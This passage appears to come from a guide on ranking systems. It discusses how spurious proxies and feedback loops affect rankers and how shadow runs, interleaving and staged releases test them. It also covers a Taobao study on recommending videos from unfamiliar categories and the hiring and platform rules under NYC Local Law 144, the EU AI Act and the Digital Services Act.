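Offline tests use past queries and candidates. A hiring ranker tested on experienced applicants in spring may have to rank mostly new graduates in summer, and a proxy that made no difference in the tests could then determine their order.

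The people who supply the items also adapt to the ranker. If a search engine favours pages with bullet points, publishers will add them. An offline test measures the effect based on how common bullet points are today, but they may be much more common next year. Adaptation can also make a legitimate feature spurious. Bullet points might be a sign of careful editing while few people use them, but they stop being informative once everyone adds them to rank higher.

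Finally, a ranker influences its own future training data. If it overrates a video, people see the video, lose interest, and leave a record that can correct the mistake, but if it underrates a video, nobody sees it and no such record exists. Similarly, a hiring ranker that penalises a women's college will lead to fewer hires from that college, and the next version may learn from this to rank its graduates lower.

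### Shadow runs, interleaving and staged releases

Even a clean review leaves a considerable chance that a proxy remains, so introducing a ranker gradually is safer. In a shadow run, the new ranker scores live queries, but users still see the old ranker's results. The developer can compare the two lists, repeat the edit tests on current traffic and look at the items that moved most. This can detect problems caused by changed traffic without affecting anyone, but it can't show how users or publishers would respond, because they never see the new order.

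Interleaving combines both rankers' results in one list. In a common version, a coin toss decides which ranker picks first in each round, and each then adds its highest-ranked item that isn't already in the list. The ranker whose items get more clicks wins the query. Suppose 1,000 queries have a winner and the new ranker wins 540. If the rankers were equally good, the number of wins would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25) ≈ 15.8, so the result is about 2.5 standard deviations above that mean.

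Interleaving usually needs much less traffic than an experiment with separate groups, because each user in effect compares the two rankers directly. But it can reward a proxy. If people click on sensational headlines and then regret it, the ranker that favours such headlines will win. Interleaving also can't show the effect of a whole feed of short clips, because half the items come from the other ranker.

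In a staged release, a small random share of users gets the new ranker and a control group keeps the old one. This can reveal effects on whole sessions, complaints, and whether people come back. The developer should decide in advance which results would stop the release and include at least one measure that the ranker wasn't trained on.

Small groups are a problem for staged releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ in a proportion p, each arm of the experiment needs roughly

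n = 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

users. Detecting a rise in complaints from 10% to 10.2% takes about 360,000 users per arm. To detect the same rise within a group that makes up 2% of users, each arm would need 18 million. A release can therefore look safe overall while the experiment has almost no chance of noticing harm to a minority.

The developer also learns little about adaptation from a small release, because publishers have no reason to change their pages for 5% of the audience. The developer therefore has to repeat the edit tests as that share grows. If both versions learn from the same pool of new data, each will influence the other, which makes feedback harder to measure.

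Even a small release of a hiring tool affects real applicants. A shadow run alongside the existing process is a better first step, provided that recruiters don't see the new scores.

### Unfamiliar videos on Taobao

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, has a feed of short videos. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to show users more videos from unfamiliar categories, meaning those they had not seen in the past 15 days. Such videos made up only 6.2% of what people saw. The team measured how well the ranker scored these videos, rather than just taking the obvious step of pushing more of them into the feed. It divided predicted clicks by actual clicks, so a ratio of 1 is ideal.

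| Videos | Predicted clicks / actual clicks |
|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 1.042 |
| Unfamiliar categories | 1.147 |
| Unfamiliar categories, with boosted exposure | 1.241 |

On average, an unfamiliar video that people click 10% of the time would get about the same score as a familiar one that they click 11% of the time. Fan and colleagues explain that the ranker has little information about a user's interest in an unfamiliar category, so it relies instead on how much the category's usual audience likes it. The category's general popularity is therefore a proxy for the user's own taste.

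These figures suggested that adding unfamiliar videos indiscriminately would go badly, so the team collected videos that the ranker had scored highly for a user over the past 30 days but that had never been shown to them. They kept only those from unfamiliar categories. They argue that the ranker can give a confidently high score only when it has enough information about the user.

Fan and colleagues tested adding the selected unfamiliar videos on live traffic for more than a week, with 10% of users as a control group and 5% to 10% in each treatment group. The number of unfamiliar categories that people discovered rose by 3.47%, and total views did not change significantly. Adding random unfamiliar videos had no significant effect on either measure. Completed views rose by 2.62% with the selected videos, which Fan and colleagues treat as evidence of relevance, but completed views can also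 rise because videos are shorter.

The fix worked around the ranker's error without correcting it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same blind spots as the ranker, because it still depends on the ranker's scores. The share of unfamiliar content rose by 8.91 percentage points for the most active users but not for the least active, who had few high-scoring videos to reuse. Developers should look for such differences before extending a release to everyone. Fan and colleagues recommend that other teams check their ranker's predictions on unfamiliar content before choosing a remedy, which takes little effort and could keep them from choosing a bad one.

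### What the law requires

A law can require a company to measure outcomes by group without requiring it to find the feature that causes any gap. The table summarises three sets of rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Rules | Status | Must someone measure outcomes by group? | Must someone find the feature responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Yes, by sex, race and ethnicity | No |
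| EU AI Act, for hiring systems | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 | No specific measure, but developers must examine their data for bias | Not expressly, but they must take steps to detect and reduce bias |
| EU Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | In force | No specific measure | No, but platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommenders |

Local Law 144 requires employers to audit automated hiring tools and notify candidates about them, and the city has enforced it since July 2023 (CIO Dive covered the final rule). The duty falls on the employer, though employers will often need data from the developer. The audit compares groups by an impact ratio:

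impact ratio = rate for this group / rate for the group with the highest rate

For a tool that gives scores, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median. This suits a ranker badly because if half of the women and half of the men score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the ten applicants the employer reads are all men. The audit also doesn't cover age, so it would miss a proxy for age.

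Employers have to publish the results, but under the city's guidance they don't have to act on them, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other laws may still give them a reason to act. New York State now expressly prohibits practices that have a discriminatory impact, whatever the intent (Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026)). JD Supra adds that the legal test covers whether a practice is necessary for the business and whether a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose. An employer can hardly answer these questions without knowing which features produce the gap.

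A state audit in December 2025 called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). Enforcement may be changing now that the agency has a new commissioner and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

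The EU AI Act treats software that analyses CVs as high-risk. Its main duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 generally fall under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

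The duties are closer to a search for proxies than New York's audit is. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers must also address their assumptions about what the data measure, which should include the assumption that past hiring decisions are a good label for ability. However, the article concerns the data and doesn't require developers to identify which features the trained ranker uses. A separate provision, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback from biased outputs into later training.

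Testing for stand-ins often requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The amended Act permits developers to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, aren't sufficient. They must restrict access to the data, delete them afterwards and not pass them to other parties, which could make it hard to use outside reviewers. The permission already applies, so developers can start testing before December 2027. It also covers recommenders and other systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't oblige their developers to look for bias.

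The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their systems pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. They must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their recommenders, and pay for an independent annual audit. All but the smallest online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. A platform could meet this requirement by listing watch time and past likes, without investigating whether its model favours short videos.
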